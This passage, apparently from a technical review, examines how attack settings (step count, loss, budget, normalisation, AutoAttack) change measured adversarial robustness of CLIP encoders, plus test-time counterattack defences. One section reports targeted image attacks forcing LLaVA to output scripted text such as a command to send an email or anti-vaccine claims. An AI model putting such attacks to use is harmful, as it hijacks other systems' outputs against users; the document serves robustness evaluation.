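Most of the drop in the ViT-B/16's survival came in the first 50 steps. In a separate set of runs, its survival was 61.2% after 10 steps, 17.4% after 50 and 8.3% after 200. The 50-step attack was slightly stronger because it had ten runs per step size instead of five. A further test at 500 steps left 5.9%, so the attack had not quite converged at 200. The first 40 extra steps removed about 44 percentage points, the next 150 about 9, and the last 300 about 2.

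These figures count an image as surviving if the correct class still scores higher than the class that was its closest rival before the attack, even if another class has overtaken it. Huang and colleagues therefore also ran Auto-PGD, a standard attack based on PGD that adjusts its own step size, and counted every misclassification. The table shows survival for six of the 11 encoders they listed individually. The last column is calculated from the other two.

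| Encoder | 10 steps | 100 steps | Share of the 10-step survivors lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ViT-S/16 | 81.6% | 80.5% | 1% |
| DeiT3 ViT-B/16 | 74.0% | 55.7% | 25% |
| ConvNeXt-Small | 55.5% | 28.0% | 50% |
| ResNet-18 | 39.8% | 38.1% | 4% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 35.0% | 16.9% | 52% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 21.2% | 7.8% | 63% |

CLIP lost a moderate 13.4 points, but this was the largest relative loss of the 11. The short attack had already made CLIP misclassify most of the images, and the longer one made it misclassify almost two thirds of the rest. ResNet-18 also had a fairly low score after 10 steps, but it classified almost all of its remaining images correctly under the longer attack.

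### The budget limits what extra steps can change

A longer attack can lower accuracy only if some images survive the shorter one, so the effect of extra steps depends on the perturbation budget. The next table compares the 10-step results of Huang and colleagues with the 100-step survival rates given earlier, as medians over the 42 encoders. The median loss differs from the gap between the two median survival rates because it is the median of the encoders' individual losses.

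| Budget ε | Survival, 10 steps | Survival, 100 steps | Median loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25/255 | 66.7% | 56.1% | 6.8 |
| 0.375/255 | 48.7% | 33.9% | 9.8 |
| 0.5/255 | 33.4% | 17.8% | 10.7 |
| 0.75/255 | 15.1% | 4.7% | 6.4 |
| 1/255 | 6.2% | 1.3% | 3.8 |

Running the attack longer lowers accuracy by the most percentage points at a budget of about 0.5/255, and by less at larger budgets. At 1/255, the longer attack succeeds on most of the images that survived the short one, but so few survived that accuracy hardly changes. A test of the original CLIP at 2/255 or 4/255 would therefore look insensitive to the number of steps, because accuracy is already close to zero.

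More attack steps bring an image's measured breaking point, the smallest perturbation found to cause an error, down towards its true value. This changes the result at a given budget only if the measured breaking point moves from above that budget to below it. Extra steps therefore have the most effect when many images have breaking points close to the budget. For an adversarially fine-tuned encoder, a test of how much extra steps matter needs to use budgets near or above the training budget.

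### Why an image can survive 10 steps and fail at 200

To explain the differences between encoders, Huang and colleagues split the margin left after an attack into three parts. Let M be the clean margin and P the drop in margin that the linear estimate predicts. For an ℓ∞ budget, P is the familiar ε‖g‖₁. For an ℓ2 budget it is ε‖g‖₂, where ‖g‖₂ is the length of the gradient. Let D₁ be the drop that a single step of full size achieves, and Dₖ the drop after k steps. Dividing by P gives three numbers:

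- Margin slack, λ = M / P, is the clean margin relative to the predicted drop.
- One-step shortfall, κ = (P − D₁) / P, is the part of the predicted drop that the single step fails to achieve.
- Drift, ρ = (Dₖ − D₁) / P, is the extra drop that the iterative attack achieves beyond the single step.

It follows that M = λP, D₁ = (1 − κ)P and Dₖ = D₁ + ρP. The margin left after k steps is

M − Dₖ = λP − (1 − κ)P − ρP = P(λ + κ − 1 − ρ).

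Dividing by P gives the normalised remaining margin,

m = λ + κ − 1 − ρ,

and the image survives if m is positive.

Suppose an image has a margin of 0.12 and a predicted drop of 0.10, so λ = 1.2. A single step lowers the margin by 0.07, so the shortfall is κ = 0.3. The remaining margin is m = 0.5 − ρ, where ρ is the drift. If a 10-step attack lowers the margin by 0.11, the drift is 0.4 and m = 0.1, so the attack fails. If a 200-step attack lowers it by 0.13, the drift is 0.6 and m = −0.1, so the attack succeeds. Unlike the slack and the shortfall, the drift depends on the number of steps, and here an increase of 0.1 or more from its 10-step value is enough for the attack to succeed.

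Drift largely measures how much the attack gains by changing direction. Huang and colleagues saved the perturbations for 600 images on six encoders and compared each with the direction of the first gradient. Ranking the images by the gain from moving sideways, at right angles to that direction, gave almost the same order as ranking them by drift. Among the images that survived 10 steps, the perturbations for those that later failed at 200 steps had already moved sideways by a median of 93% of the budget, compared with 56% for images that survived both attacks.

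### What the 10-step score leaves out

Huang and colleagues found that encoders with a higher median drift at 10 steps tended to lose more by 200 steps. The rank correlation between drift and the later loss was +0.811, where 1 means the two quantities put the encoders in the same order, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means the orders are opposite. Survival at 10 steps did not help predict the later loss, with a rank correlation of −0.006.

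Very different images can have the same remaining margin. For example, if two images have a slack of 1.2, one with no shortfall and a drift of 0.1 and the other with a shortfall of 0.8 and a drift of 0.9, both have m = 0.1 after 10 steps. On the first image, a single step achieves the whole predicted drop, and further steps add little. On the second, a single step achieves only a fifth of the predicted drop, and the attack makes up the rest by changing direction. Since changing direction has already helped so much on the second image, the attack can probably lower the margin further by continuing to do so.

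In measurements, images with low drift and shortfall survived long attacks more often than images with high values of both. Huang and colleagues compared images on which DeiT3 ViT-B/16 had similar slack and a similar difference between drift and shortfall. After 200 steps, 11 of the 12 images with low drift and shortfall had survived, compared with 6 of the 18 with high values of both. These groups are very small, but a larger test on five encoders gave a similar result. Among images that had survived 200 steps, a 500-step attack broke none of the 478 with low drift and shortfall and 79 of the 283 with high values.

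CLIP ViT-B/16 is in the riskier group. Its earlier figures at 1/255 correspond to a median shortfall of 0.87 and a median drift of 0.94. The next table gives the drift of eight encoders at an ℓ2 budget of 0.25 and the points of survival each lost between 10 and 200 steps. Huang and colleagues repeated the test on the full ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and trained new linear layers for it.

| Encoder | Median drift at 10 steps, 100 classes | Points lost, 100 classes | Points lost, 1,000 classes |
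|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ViT-S/16 | 0.16 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.18 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| DINOv2 ViT-S/14 | 0.41 | 11.4 | 6.8 |
| DeiT3 ViT-B/16 | 0.43 | 15.5 | 13.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.49 | 17.6 | 6.6 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.57 | 30.5 | 15.2 |
| ViT-B/16, supervised | 0.68 | 51.7 | 35.3 |
| Swin-B | 0.94 | 45.4 | 35.3 |

Seven of the eight encoders lost fewer points of accuracy to the longer attack when there were 1,000 classes. With more classes, the closest wrong class tends to be closer, so the short attack probably caused more misclassifications and left fewer correctly classified images for the longer attack to change. The ranking of the encoders changed little.

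Drift can warn of a large loss of accuracy but doesn't predict its size precisely. For example, Swin-B has much more drift than the supervised ViT-B/16 but lost less accuracy. Many of the 42 encoders are also closely related, such as five sizes of ResNet. When Huang and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole families, the correlation of 0.811 had a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.95. In 11 encoders they had kept out of the main analysis, the correlation was 0.88.

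### Adversarially trained encoders

Lengthening the attack from 10 to 200 steps at an ℓ2 budget of 0.25 did not reduce survival for the four adversarially trained encoders that Huang and colleagues compared with ordinary ones. The four are versions of ResNet-18, ConvNeXt-B, Swin-B and CLIP ViT-L/14. The comparison covered 3,432 cases in which both encoders in a pair classified the clean image correctly.

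This stability comes mostly from greater slack. The median slack rose by between 4.3 and 39.2, depending on the pair, while drift fell by as much as 0.93 in one pair and hardly changed in another. With a slack above 5, an attack has to lower the margin by more than five times the predicted drop to break the image. Drift in the ordinary encoders above adds less than one times the predicted drop, so more steps were unlikely to break these images.

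This is strong evidence about a small budget, but it doesn't settle what happens at 4/255. Slack shrinks in proportion as the budget grows, because the predicted drop P contains ε. On a 224 by 224 image, 4/255 allows an ℓ2 distance of up to 6.1, about 24 times the budget in this experiment. The predicted drop could therefore be up to 24 times as large. A slack of 6 would then fall to about 0.25, and the image would probably fail within a few steps. A slack of 30 would fall to about 1.2, as in the worked example, and survival would again depend on drift and therefore on the number of steps. (These are worst cases, since the factor of 24 assumes that every pixel value has an equally large gradient.)

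Much lighter training reduces the effect of extra steps but doesn't remove it. Huang and colleagues trained small add-on weights for the supervised ViT-B/16 on 5% of the ImageNet-100 training images, with a loss that penalises drift and protects slack. This raised survival from 61.2% to 73.1% at 10 attack steps and from 8.3% to 37.9% at 200. Survival still fell by 35.2 points between 10 and 200 steps, compared with 52.9 points without the added weights.

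### Fine-tuned CLIP encoders at their training budget

The cleanest test would run one attack on one fine-tuned CLIP encoder at 10, 20, 50 and 100 steps, using the same budget as in training. Published tests often fix the number of steps. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Zero-Shot CLIP with Confidence-Aware Weighting* (2025) varies "attack strength" by changing the budget (1/255, 2/255 and 4/255), always with 100 steps. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* uses 100 steps at 4/255, while *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) uses 10 at the same budget.

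Comparing scores from different papers doesn't show how much extra steps change the measured accuracy. Three teams tested ViT-B/32 encoders trained with TeCoA at 1/255, all at a test budget of 4/255. Jiang and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 6.5% with 10 steps, Dong and colleagues 8.4% with 20, and Schlarmann and colleagues 9.6% with two attacks of 100 steps each. Accuracy rises as the attacks get longer, which extra steps can't explain. The differences must come from something else, such as the fine-tuning, the choice of datasets or the size of the attacked images, and they are large enough to hide any effect of the number of steps.

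Tests that run both PGD-20 and AutoAttack on the same encoders give better evidence. AutoAttack's versions of PGD normally run for 100 steps, so if 20 steps were far too few, AutoAttack should find many more adversarial images. *AGFT* (2026), which introduces a fine-tuning method of that name, makes this comparison for several older methods, each tested at the perturbation budget it was trained with. The table shows average accuracy in percent for three of them. Their budgets are not all the same, so the rows can't be used to rank the methods.

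| Encoder | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLADIATOR | 60.3 | 43.5 | 41.9 | 1.6 |
| TGA-ZSR | 50.1 | 31.8 | 30.7 | 1.1 |
| TeCoA | 38.2 | 14.8 | 13.2 | 1.6 |

At 1/255, replacing PGD-20 with AutoAttack also lowered the accuracy of Dong and colleagues' hierarchical encoder by 1.6 points. The encoder loses about 17 points for each additional 1/255 around this budget, so raising the budget to 1.1/255 would have lowered its accuracy by about the same amount.

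Extra steps probably account for only part of these gaps, since AutoAttack also changes the losses and step sizes. But the comparison starts at 20 steps, so it doesn't show what a 10-step test would have missed. A 1.6-point gap also matters more when the score is low, since it is 11% of TeCoA's remaining accuracy but only 4% of GLADIATOR's.

The TGA-ZSR encoder in *AGFT* kept 30.7% accuracy under AutoAttack at 2/255, but the one that Xing and colleagues tested, described earlier, had almost none left at only 1/255, also under AutoAttack. Either the two encoders differ greatly despite the shared method, or the attacks did. A small gap for one trained encoder therefore does not guarantee a small gap for another.

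Encoders trained against short attacks can also be robust to longer ones. *AGFT* fine-tunes its encoders against two-step attacks, yet their accuracy drops only slightly from PGD-20 to AutoAttack. The results of Schlarmann and colleagues at 1/255 are consistent with this. The original TeCoA encoder, trained for ten passes over the data with two-step attacks, and their own TeCoA encoder, trained for two passes with ten-step attacks, both classified 38.2% of zero-shot images correctly under 100-step attacks.

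### Forcing an exact sentence takes thousands of steps

Attacks with harder goals can need far more steps. Schlarmann and colleagues used 10,000 steps for the targeted attack on LLaVA described earlier, which succeeded in all 150 attempts with the original CLIP encoder at 2/255. When they repeated it with 500 steps, it succeeded in only 89, or 59.3%. The number of successes after 500 steps varied widely with the target:

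| Target output | Successes out of 25 after 500 steps |
|---|---|
| An insult and a refusal to answer | 25 |
| Advice to sell stocks | 19 |
| An instruction to visit a web address | 14 |
| A claim about side effects of vaccination | 13 |
| A warning against vaccines, with a web address | 11 |
| A command to send an email | 7 |

The email command, which looks like computer code, was the hardest. Strings that would rarely appear in a caption may need more optimisation, though the vaccination claim is ordinary English and wasn't easy either. Its images also came from a different source, so the rows are not perfectly comparable.

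With 500 steps, the attack succeeded 59% of the time at 2/255 and every time at 4/255. With 10,000 steps, it succeeded every time at both budgets. The difference at 500 steps therefore came from stopping the search too early at 2/255, but a tester who ran only 500 steps would attribute it to the budget.

Making LLaVA's output worse is much easier. With the original encoder, several 100-step attacks were enough to ruin its scores at 2/255. In classification, too, an attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class, so many different changes to the image can work.

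To produce an exact sentence, the attack must make the model choose the right token, a word or piece of a word, at every position. If the target has 12 tokens and each is right in 90% of cases, independently of the others, the whole sentence is right in 0.9¹², or 28%, of cases. At 99% per token, this rises to 89%. The attack therefore has to keep improving long after most of the tokens are right. A step that helps one token can also hurt another, which slows the search. With a larger perturbation budget, more images produce the whole sentence, so the attack can reach one sooner.

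The attack never succeeded against the four fine-tuned encoders at 2/255, even after the full 10,000 steps, so stopping after a few hundred steps does not explain the failure. With 150 attempts per encoder, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2%. The few successes against TeCoA² and FARE² at 4/255 also came from attacks of 10,000 steps.

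## What else in the attack changes the score at the same budget and step count?

Two attacks with the same perturbation budget and number of steps can give different scores. They may maximise different losses, use different numerical precision, or apply the budget to different versions of the image. For adversarially fine-tuned CLIP classifiers, the choice of attack usually changes average accuracy by one to three percentage points. In one test of a captioning system, a better attack cut the score from 55.6 to 21.7.

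### The loss that the attack maximises

PGD follows the gradient of a loss, so the loss decides which way each pixel value moves. Most attacks use cross-entropy. If Mₖ is the lead of the correct class over wrong class k, the cross-entropy is

L = log(1 + Σₖ exp(−Mₖ)),

where the sum covers all the wrong classes. Every wrong class contributes, so the attack may put effort into classes that are too far behind to win. If the correct class is far ahead of all the others, every exponential is close to zero and the loss is almost flat.

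Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner proposed an alternative in 2017 that uses the margin directly:

L = maxₖ sₖ − s_y = −M.

The CW loss is positive exactly when the model misclassifies the image, and it doesn't flatten when the model is confident. Papers on CLIP often report a "CW" score at a fixed budget, usually from running PGD with this loss.

The difference of logits ratio (DLR), which Croce and Hein introduced with AutoAttack, divides the margin by the spread of the top scores. (Logits are the class scores before the model turns them into probabilities.) With the scores sorted so that s₁ is the highest and s₃ the third highest, the loss is

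L = −M / (s₁ − s₃).

Suppose the correct class has a similarity of 0.30 and two wrong classes have 0.25 and 0.15. The next table gives the three losses for these similarities, before and after multiplying them by 100.

| Loss | Original scores | Scores × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1.03 | 0.007 |
| Carlini-Wagner | −0.05 | −5 |
| DLR | −0.33 | −0.33 |

The prediction is the same in both columns. The scale doesn't affect PGD on the Carlini-Wagner loss either, because multiplying a gradient by 100 leaves its sign unchanged. It does affect PGD on cross-entropy, because it changes how much weight each wrong class receives.

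All three losses are untargeted, meaning that any wrong answer will do. A targeted attack picks one wrong class t and tries to make the model choose it, and the tester repeats the attack for several values of t. The targeted DLR loss is

L = −(s_y − sₜ) / (s₁ − (s₃ + s₄)/2).

Targeted attacks help when another class is easier to reach than the closest rival. In an earlier example, the closest rival needed a budget of 1.3/255 to overtake the correct class, while another class needed only 0.8/255. At a budget of 1/255, an attack that keeps pushing the closest rival fails, but one that targets the other class succeeds.

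Schlarmann and colleagues used the targeted DLR loss and described the untargeted version, which Mao and colleagues had used, as weaker. Switching to the targeted loss should lower measured accuracy, though they did not report by how much. Both versions need a third class score, and PCAM has only two classes, so they attacked that dataset with cross-entropy alone.

### How AutoAttack combines attacks

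AutoAttack runs four attacks in turn, and an image counts as robust only if it survives all of them. In the standard version, these are:

- PGD with adaptive step sizes on cross-entropy, for 100 steps.
- The same kind of PGD on targeted DLR, for 100 steps against each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.
- A targeted version of the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary.
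- Square Attack, which tries random square-shaped changes and needs only the model's scores, not its gradient.

Square Attack is there to catch models with masked gradients.

The adaptive PGD takes large steps early to explore the permitted region, then smaller ones to refine the result. It starts with a step size of 2ε, large enough to move a pixel value across its whole permitted range. In a 100-step run, it checks progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the step size didn't change at the last check and the best loss hasn't improved since. After halving, the attack resumes from the best image found so far. At a budget of 4/255, the step size starts at 8/255 and can be down to 1/255 after step 57.

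### The same encoders under different attacks

Xing and colleagues ran PGD-10, a ten-step Carlini-Wagner attack and AutoAttack on the same ViT-B/32 encoders, all with a budget of 1/255. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, over 14 datasets.

| Encoder | PGD-10 | CW-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 3.1 | 3.9 | 0.05 |
| FARE | 21.9 | 23.4 | 21.0 |
| TeCoA | 33.8 | 33.0 | 32.2 |
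| PMG-AFT | 35.9 | 34.9 | 33.9 |
| TGA-ZSR | 37.9 | 38.2 | 0.07 |
| AdvFLYP, basic version | 36.0 | 35.9 | 34.9 |
| AdvFLYP, full version | 39.2 | 38.3 | 37.7 |

The fine-tuned encoders other than TGA-ZSR lose 0.9 to 2.0 points of accuracy when AutoAttack replaces PGD-10. Switching the ten-step attack's loss from cross-entropy to Carlini-Wagner changes accuracy by at most 1.4 points; it lowers accuracy for TeCoA and PMG-AFT but raises it for FARE.

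Which loss makes the attack stronger also depends on the budget. At 4/255, TeCoA keeps 5.4% accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack, 4.4% under PGD-10 and 2.5% under AutoAttack. The gap between PGD-10 and AutoAttack is about two points at both budgets, but it grows from 5% of the PGD-10 score at 1/255 to 43% at 4/255.

On Stanford Cars, the original CLIP keeps 2.4% accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack at 1/255, 2.3% at 2/255 and 2.4% at 4/255, while PGD-10 reduces accuracy to almost zero at all three budgets. The Carlini-Wagner score doesn't fall when the budget quadruples, which suggests that the attack is stuck. This would happen, for example, if two classes had identical texts, because the closest rival would always tie with the correct class and the margin between them would have no gradient.

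TGA-ZSR is the outlier. Yu, Zhang and Xu (2024) introduced it in *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness* and trained it on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Zero-Shot CLIP with Confidence-Aware Weighting* repeats their AutoAttack result, an average of 31.6% at 1/255. Xing and colleagues retrained the method on ImageNet, and their version collapsed. Attacks using the cross-entropy and Carlini-Wagner losses both failed to reveal the weakness, so agreement between two losses doesn't prove that an attack is strong. Separate scores for AutoAttack's four attacks would show whether masked gradients were the cause.

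*Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* compares the same three kinds of attack at 1/255, but with 100 PGD steps. Its method, SAFT, trains the encoder against several descriptions of each class instead of one fixed sentence. All the encoders are ViT-B/32 models trained on Tiny-ImageNet, and the figures are averages over 15 other datasets.

| Encoder | PGD-100 | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
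| TeCoA | 26.0 | 23.9 | 23.6 |
| PMG-AFT | 27.5 | 25.8 | 26.7 |
| TGA-ZSR | 31.5 | 29.9 | 28.9 |
| SAFT | 35.4 | 37.5 | 30.1 |

SAFT's measured lead over TGA-ZSR depends heavily on the attack. It is 7.5 points under the Carlini-Wagner attack, 3.9 under PGD-100 and only 1.2 under AutoAttack. The 7.5-point lead is mostly due to the Carlini-Wagner attack failing on SAFT, which keeps 7.4 points more accuracy under that attack than under AutoAttack.

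Some of these results are hard to reconcile. On ImageNet, PMG-AFT keeps 15.0% accuracy under PGD-100 but 19.2% under AutoAttack, although AutoAttack includes a stronger form of PGD. The two evaluations probably differed in something besides the attack, such as the sample of images.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Zero-Shot CLIP with Confidence-Aware Weighting* gives more consistent results. Its own encoder averages 34.9% under both PGD-100 and Carlini-Wagner and 33.5% under AutoAttack. PGD-100 has as many steps as each PGD run in AutoAttack, so the 1.4-point gap must come from the losses, the step sizes or the additional attacks. The paper sets the PGD step size equal to the budget. If PGD starts from the original image, each pixel value can then only stay unchanged or move to one of the two edges of its range, so the search is coarse.

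### A captioning score that fell by more than half

The effects are larger when the encoder is part of a system that writes text. Schlarmann and colleagues compared two attacks on OpenFlamingo, using 200 images from the captioning dataset COCO and 200 from the question-answering dataset VQAv2. One was a single attack that Schlarmann and Hein published in 2023, and the other was the new ensemble used for the captioning and question-answering results in earlier sections. COCO scores use CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches captions written by people, and VQAv2 scores are accuracies in percent.

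| Dataset and encoder | Older attack, 2/255 | Ensemble, 2/255 | Older attack, 4/255 | Ensemble, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, CLIP | 5.7 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| COCO, FARE⁴ | 67.9 | 30.4 | 55.6 | 21.7 |
| VQAv2, CLIP | 6.9 | 4.6 | 6.5 | 4.1 |
| VQAv2, FARE⁴ | 38.0 | 26.3 | 29.8 | 21.4 |

With FARE⁴ on COCO, switching from the older attack to the ensemble lowers the score far more than doubling the budget does. FARE⁴ scores 25 points lower under the ensemble at 2/255 than under the older attack at 4/255. At 4/255, it keeps about three quarters of its clean captioning score of 74.1 under the older attack, but less than a third under the ensemble. The difference between the attacks is hard to see with the original CLIP because both reduce its scores to almost nothing.

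The ensemble was also faster, averaging 40 minutes instead of 5 hours and 8 minutes. Each COCO image has five captions written by people, and the ensemble attacks them one after another, with 100 steps each. Targeting all five probably helps because the model may still produce another good caption after an attack makes one unlikely. A final attack starts from the lowest-scoring altered image and targets the same caption again.

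For VQAv2, the ensemble attacks the five most common of the ten human answers, then runs two targeted attacks that try to make the model answer "Maybe" or "Word". Schlarmann and colleagues did not test these parts separately, so each one's effect on the score is unknown.

Much of the time saving comes from attacking only the images that earlier attacks failed to break. Suppose a fast attack takes one second per image and a slow one takes ten. Running the slow attack on 1,000 images takes 10,000 seconds. If the fast attack runs first and breaks 900 of them, the slow attack only has to run on the remaining 100, and the total falls to 2,000 seconds.

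Skipping images that an earlier attack has already broken doesn't affect accuracy, since a misclassified image counts as only one error. It can slightly raise a captioning score, because the ensemble stops attacking a COCO image once its score is below 10, even though a further attack might have reduced it to zero. This can add at most 10 points to the average, and much less if few images stop just below the threshold.

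### Numerical precision and temperature

The ensemble runs its early attacks in half precision (16 bits per number) and its final ones in single precision (32 bits). Schlarmann and colleagues say that single precision makes the attack stronger but requires more computation. Lower precision should therefore raise the measured score, but their comparison doesn't show by how much. The older attack already used single precision throughout, so precision can't explain why the ensemble did better.

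In classification, the danger of half precision depends on the loss and on CLIP's temperature, τ. CLIP divides its similarities by τ before turning them into probabilities, which multiplies the similarities by about 100 in the released models. The temperature changes the cross-entropy gradient without changing the predicted class.

In the earlier example, the image has a margin of 0.10 and an average gradient of 0.00013 per pixel value. After scaling by 100, the closest rival has a probability of about 0.00005, and the average cross-entropy gradient is about 6 × 10⁻⁷. The smallest positive number in half precision is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so the attack can still use most of the gradient. If the margin were 0.15, the average gradient would be about 4 × 10⁻⁹ and most entries would round to zero, so PGD would leave most pixel values unchanged. Using single precision helps because it can store far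 smaller numbers, and so does multiplying the loss by a large constant before computing the gradient.

Leaving out the temperature causes a different problem. If the similarities are 0.30 for the correct class and 0.25 and 0.15 for two wrong ones, unscaled cross-entropy splits the weight on the wrong classes 52% to 48%. Scaling by 100 gives the closer one more than 99.99%. With 1,000 classes and no scaling, the attack mostly lowers the correct class's similarity relative to the average of all the others. This may be an inefficient way to raise any one of them above the correct class, in which case measured accuracy would be too high.

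Papers differ in whether they include the temperature τ in this loss. Yu and colleagues include it in the cross-entropy, while Xing and colleagues include it in their training loss but not in the formula for the test attack. None of these papers measures how this choice affects the score. The effect should be small in any test that also uses the Carlini-Wagner or DLR loss, because the temperature doesn't change the direction of either attack.

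### The image to which the budget applies

Some teams apply the budget to CIFAR images at their original size, while others enlarge the images to 224 by 224 pixels first. Schlarmann and colleagues use the original size for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10, and 224 by 224 for everything else.

Attacking the enlarged image instead of the original gives the attacker more freedom. If the software enlarges a CIFAR image by copying pixels, each original value becomes a 7 by 7 block of equal values. An attack on the original image must change every value in a block by the same amount, while an attack on the enlarged image can change each one separately. The second attack can make any change the first can, so true robust accuracy can't be higher when the budget applies to the enlarged image.

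The size of the effect depends on the gradient within each block. If all 49 entries have the same sign, the attack on the small image lowers the margin as much as the attack on the enlarged one. If their signs are random and their sizes equal, most of the effects cancel, and the attack on the small image lowers the margin by only about a seventh as much. A budget of 1/255 on the enlarged image would then lower the margin about as much as 7/255 on the small one.

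Schlarmann and colleagues did not repeat their tests on enlarged images, so the effect on their encoders is unknown. CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10 contribute 9.9 points to FARE⁴'s average of 32.4% at 4/255, so a stronger attack on those three datasets couldn't lower the average by more than 9.9 points. If it lowered accuracy on each by 10 points, the average would fall by 2.3 points.

Normalisation can cause a much larger error. Before an image enters the encoder, CLIP's software subtracts a fixed mean from each colour channel and divides by a standard deviation of about 0.27. If a tester applies a budget of 4/255 after this step, the original pixel values can change by at most 0.27 × 4/255, or about 1.1/255, so the attack has only about a quarter of its stated budget.

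Applying the budget after normalisation would greatly overstate the robustness of an encoder whose accuracy falls steeply as the budget grows. The ViT-B/32 FARE encoder that Schlarmann and colleagues trained at 1/255 has 38.0% accuracy at 1/255 and 2.9% at 4/255. A test that applied a nominal 4/255 after normalisation would give about 37%. To attack normalised values correctly, the tester has to divide the budget for each colour channel by that channel's standard deviation and adjust the clipping limits. Clipping normalised values to the range from 0 to 1 would erase all detail darker than the mean, which could cause errors unrelated to the attack.

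### The class texts

A zero-shot attack also depends on the texts that describe the classes. If the attack and the classifier use different texts, the attack targets the wrong decision boundaries, and measured accuracy will tend to be too high.

*Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* illustrates this with images from six animal classes in ImageNet. It used PGD to make the images less similar to the usual short text, "A photo of a" followed by the class name. It then measured their similarity to richer descriptions from a language model, such as "A platypus looks like a beaver with a duck's bill". It also compared parts of each image with such descriptions.

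| Similarity measure | Images with lower similarity after the attack |
|---|---|
| Short text | 100% |
| Richer descriptions | 64.8% |
| Richer descriptions, compared with parts of the image | 28.6% |

Some attacked images became more similar to the richer description of their class. These percentages aren't error rates, because an image can become more similar to its correct class and still be misclassified if its similarity to a wrong class rises more. The attack also wasn't optimized against the richer descriptions. A white-box attacker would know which texts the classifier uses and target those, so the result doesn't show that better descriptions make CLIP robust.

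The wording of the prompt template matters less when the test uses suitable attacks. The same paper compared SAFT and TGA-ZSR with 13 templates on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10, using PGD-100 at 1/255. SAFT's average accuracy was 6.4 points higher than TGA-ZSR's with the template used in training. Its largest lead with any of the 12 new templates was 7.0 points, with "a tattoo of the" before the class name.

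## Do defences applied at test time hold up under larger budgets and longer attacks?

A test-time defence alters the image or the prediction when the model is used, and leaves the encoder's weights unchanged. Published scores for such defences on CLIP are often far above those of fine-tuned encoders at 4/255, and one defence keeps almost the same accuracy from 1/255 to 32/255. However, the test-time scores below come from attacks on CLIP without the defence, so they measure how well a defence repairs existing adversarial images. That is easier than resisting an attacker who knows about the defence.

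### How a counterattack works

*CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* introduced test-time counterattacks (TTC), which exploit an oddity of images altered by PGD. Small random noise moves their embeddings less than it moves the embeddings of clean images. TTC adds noise n to the image x and measures the movement relative to the length of the embedding:

q = ‖φ(x + n) − φ(x)‖ / ‖φ(x)‖.

The paper calls a low q "false stability". It argues that PGD moves an image in the directions that change its embedding most, and that random noise moves the image very little in those directions. Under much stronger noise, the embeddings of attacked images move disproportionately far.

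If q is at least 0.2, TTC treats the image as clean and passes it on with only the noise added. If q is lower, TTC runs a short PGD attack of its own. It has no label to work with, so it pushes the embedding as far as possible from its current position:

max ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖, with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 4/255.

The perturbation it finally adds is a weighted average over all the steps. With two steps, the last one gets 87% of the weight.

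TTC assumes that an attacked embedding is in the wrong place, so moving it away is likely to help, even though the procedure doesn't aim at the correct class. The direction of the move matters a lot. At an attack budget of 1/255, random noise of up to 4/255 raises CLIP's average accuracy only from 2.7% to 3.9%, while TTC raises it to 39.2%.

TTC also helps fine-tuned encoders, adding 2.5 points to a TeCoA encoder and 13.9 to a FARE encoder at 1/255. Adversarial fine-tuning makes embeddings less sensitive to small changes in the image, which makes the counterattack less effective, and FARE preserves more of that sensitivity than TeCoA does.

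### Choosing a setting without knowing the budget

TTC uses two counterattack steps against attacks at 1/255 and five against attacks at 4/255. The table gives average accuracy in percent over 16 datasets, with PGD-10 as the attack.

| Attack budget | Counterattack steps | Clean, CLIP | Clean, TTC | Attacked, CLIP | Attacked, TTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 2 | 61.51 | 59.75 | 2.70 | 39.17 |
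| 4/255 | 5 | 61.51 | 55.99 | 0.09 | 20.63 |

With five steps, average clean accuracy is 5.52 points below CLIP's, and some datasets lose far more. ImageNet accuracy falls from 59.7% to 49.4% with two steps and to 34.0% with five. Oxford Pets accuracy falls from 87.4% to 83.4% with two steps and to 64.7% with five. The average loss is smaller partly because of EuroSAT, a set of satellite images on which random noise alone raises CLIP's accuracy by 10.7 points. Without EuroSAT, the average loss with five steps would be 6.6 points.

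The two attacked scores for TTC come from different configurations, so they don't form a single robustness curve. A defender has to choose the number of defence steps before seeing any attack. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* acknowledges this problem and recommends no more than three steps when the attack budget is unknown, because too many can damage the image.

A later test indicates that TTC does worse against weak attacks when it is set for strong ones. Malik and colleagues ran TTC on 12 of the same datasets and measured a clean accuracy of 62.6%. In TTC's own paper, the average over those 12 is 62.5% with five steps and 65.5% with two, so they almost certainly used five. At 1/255 they measured 32.4%, compared with 40.6% in the original paper with two steps, though part of that gap may come from differences in the test procedure.

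The threshold for q also involves a tradeoff between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. At 1/255, with two steps, raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.4 increases accuracy under attack from 39.2% to 44.5% but lowers clean accuracy to 47.8%. Lowering it to 0.05 brings clean accuracy back to 61.6% but reduces accuracy under attack to 4.6%.

### Two kinds of attack in one table

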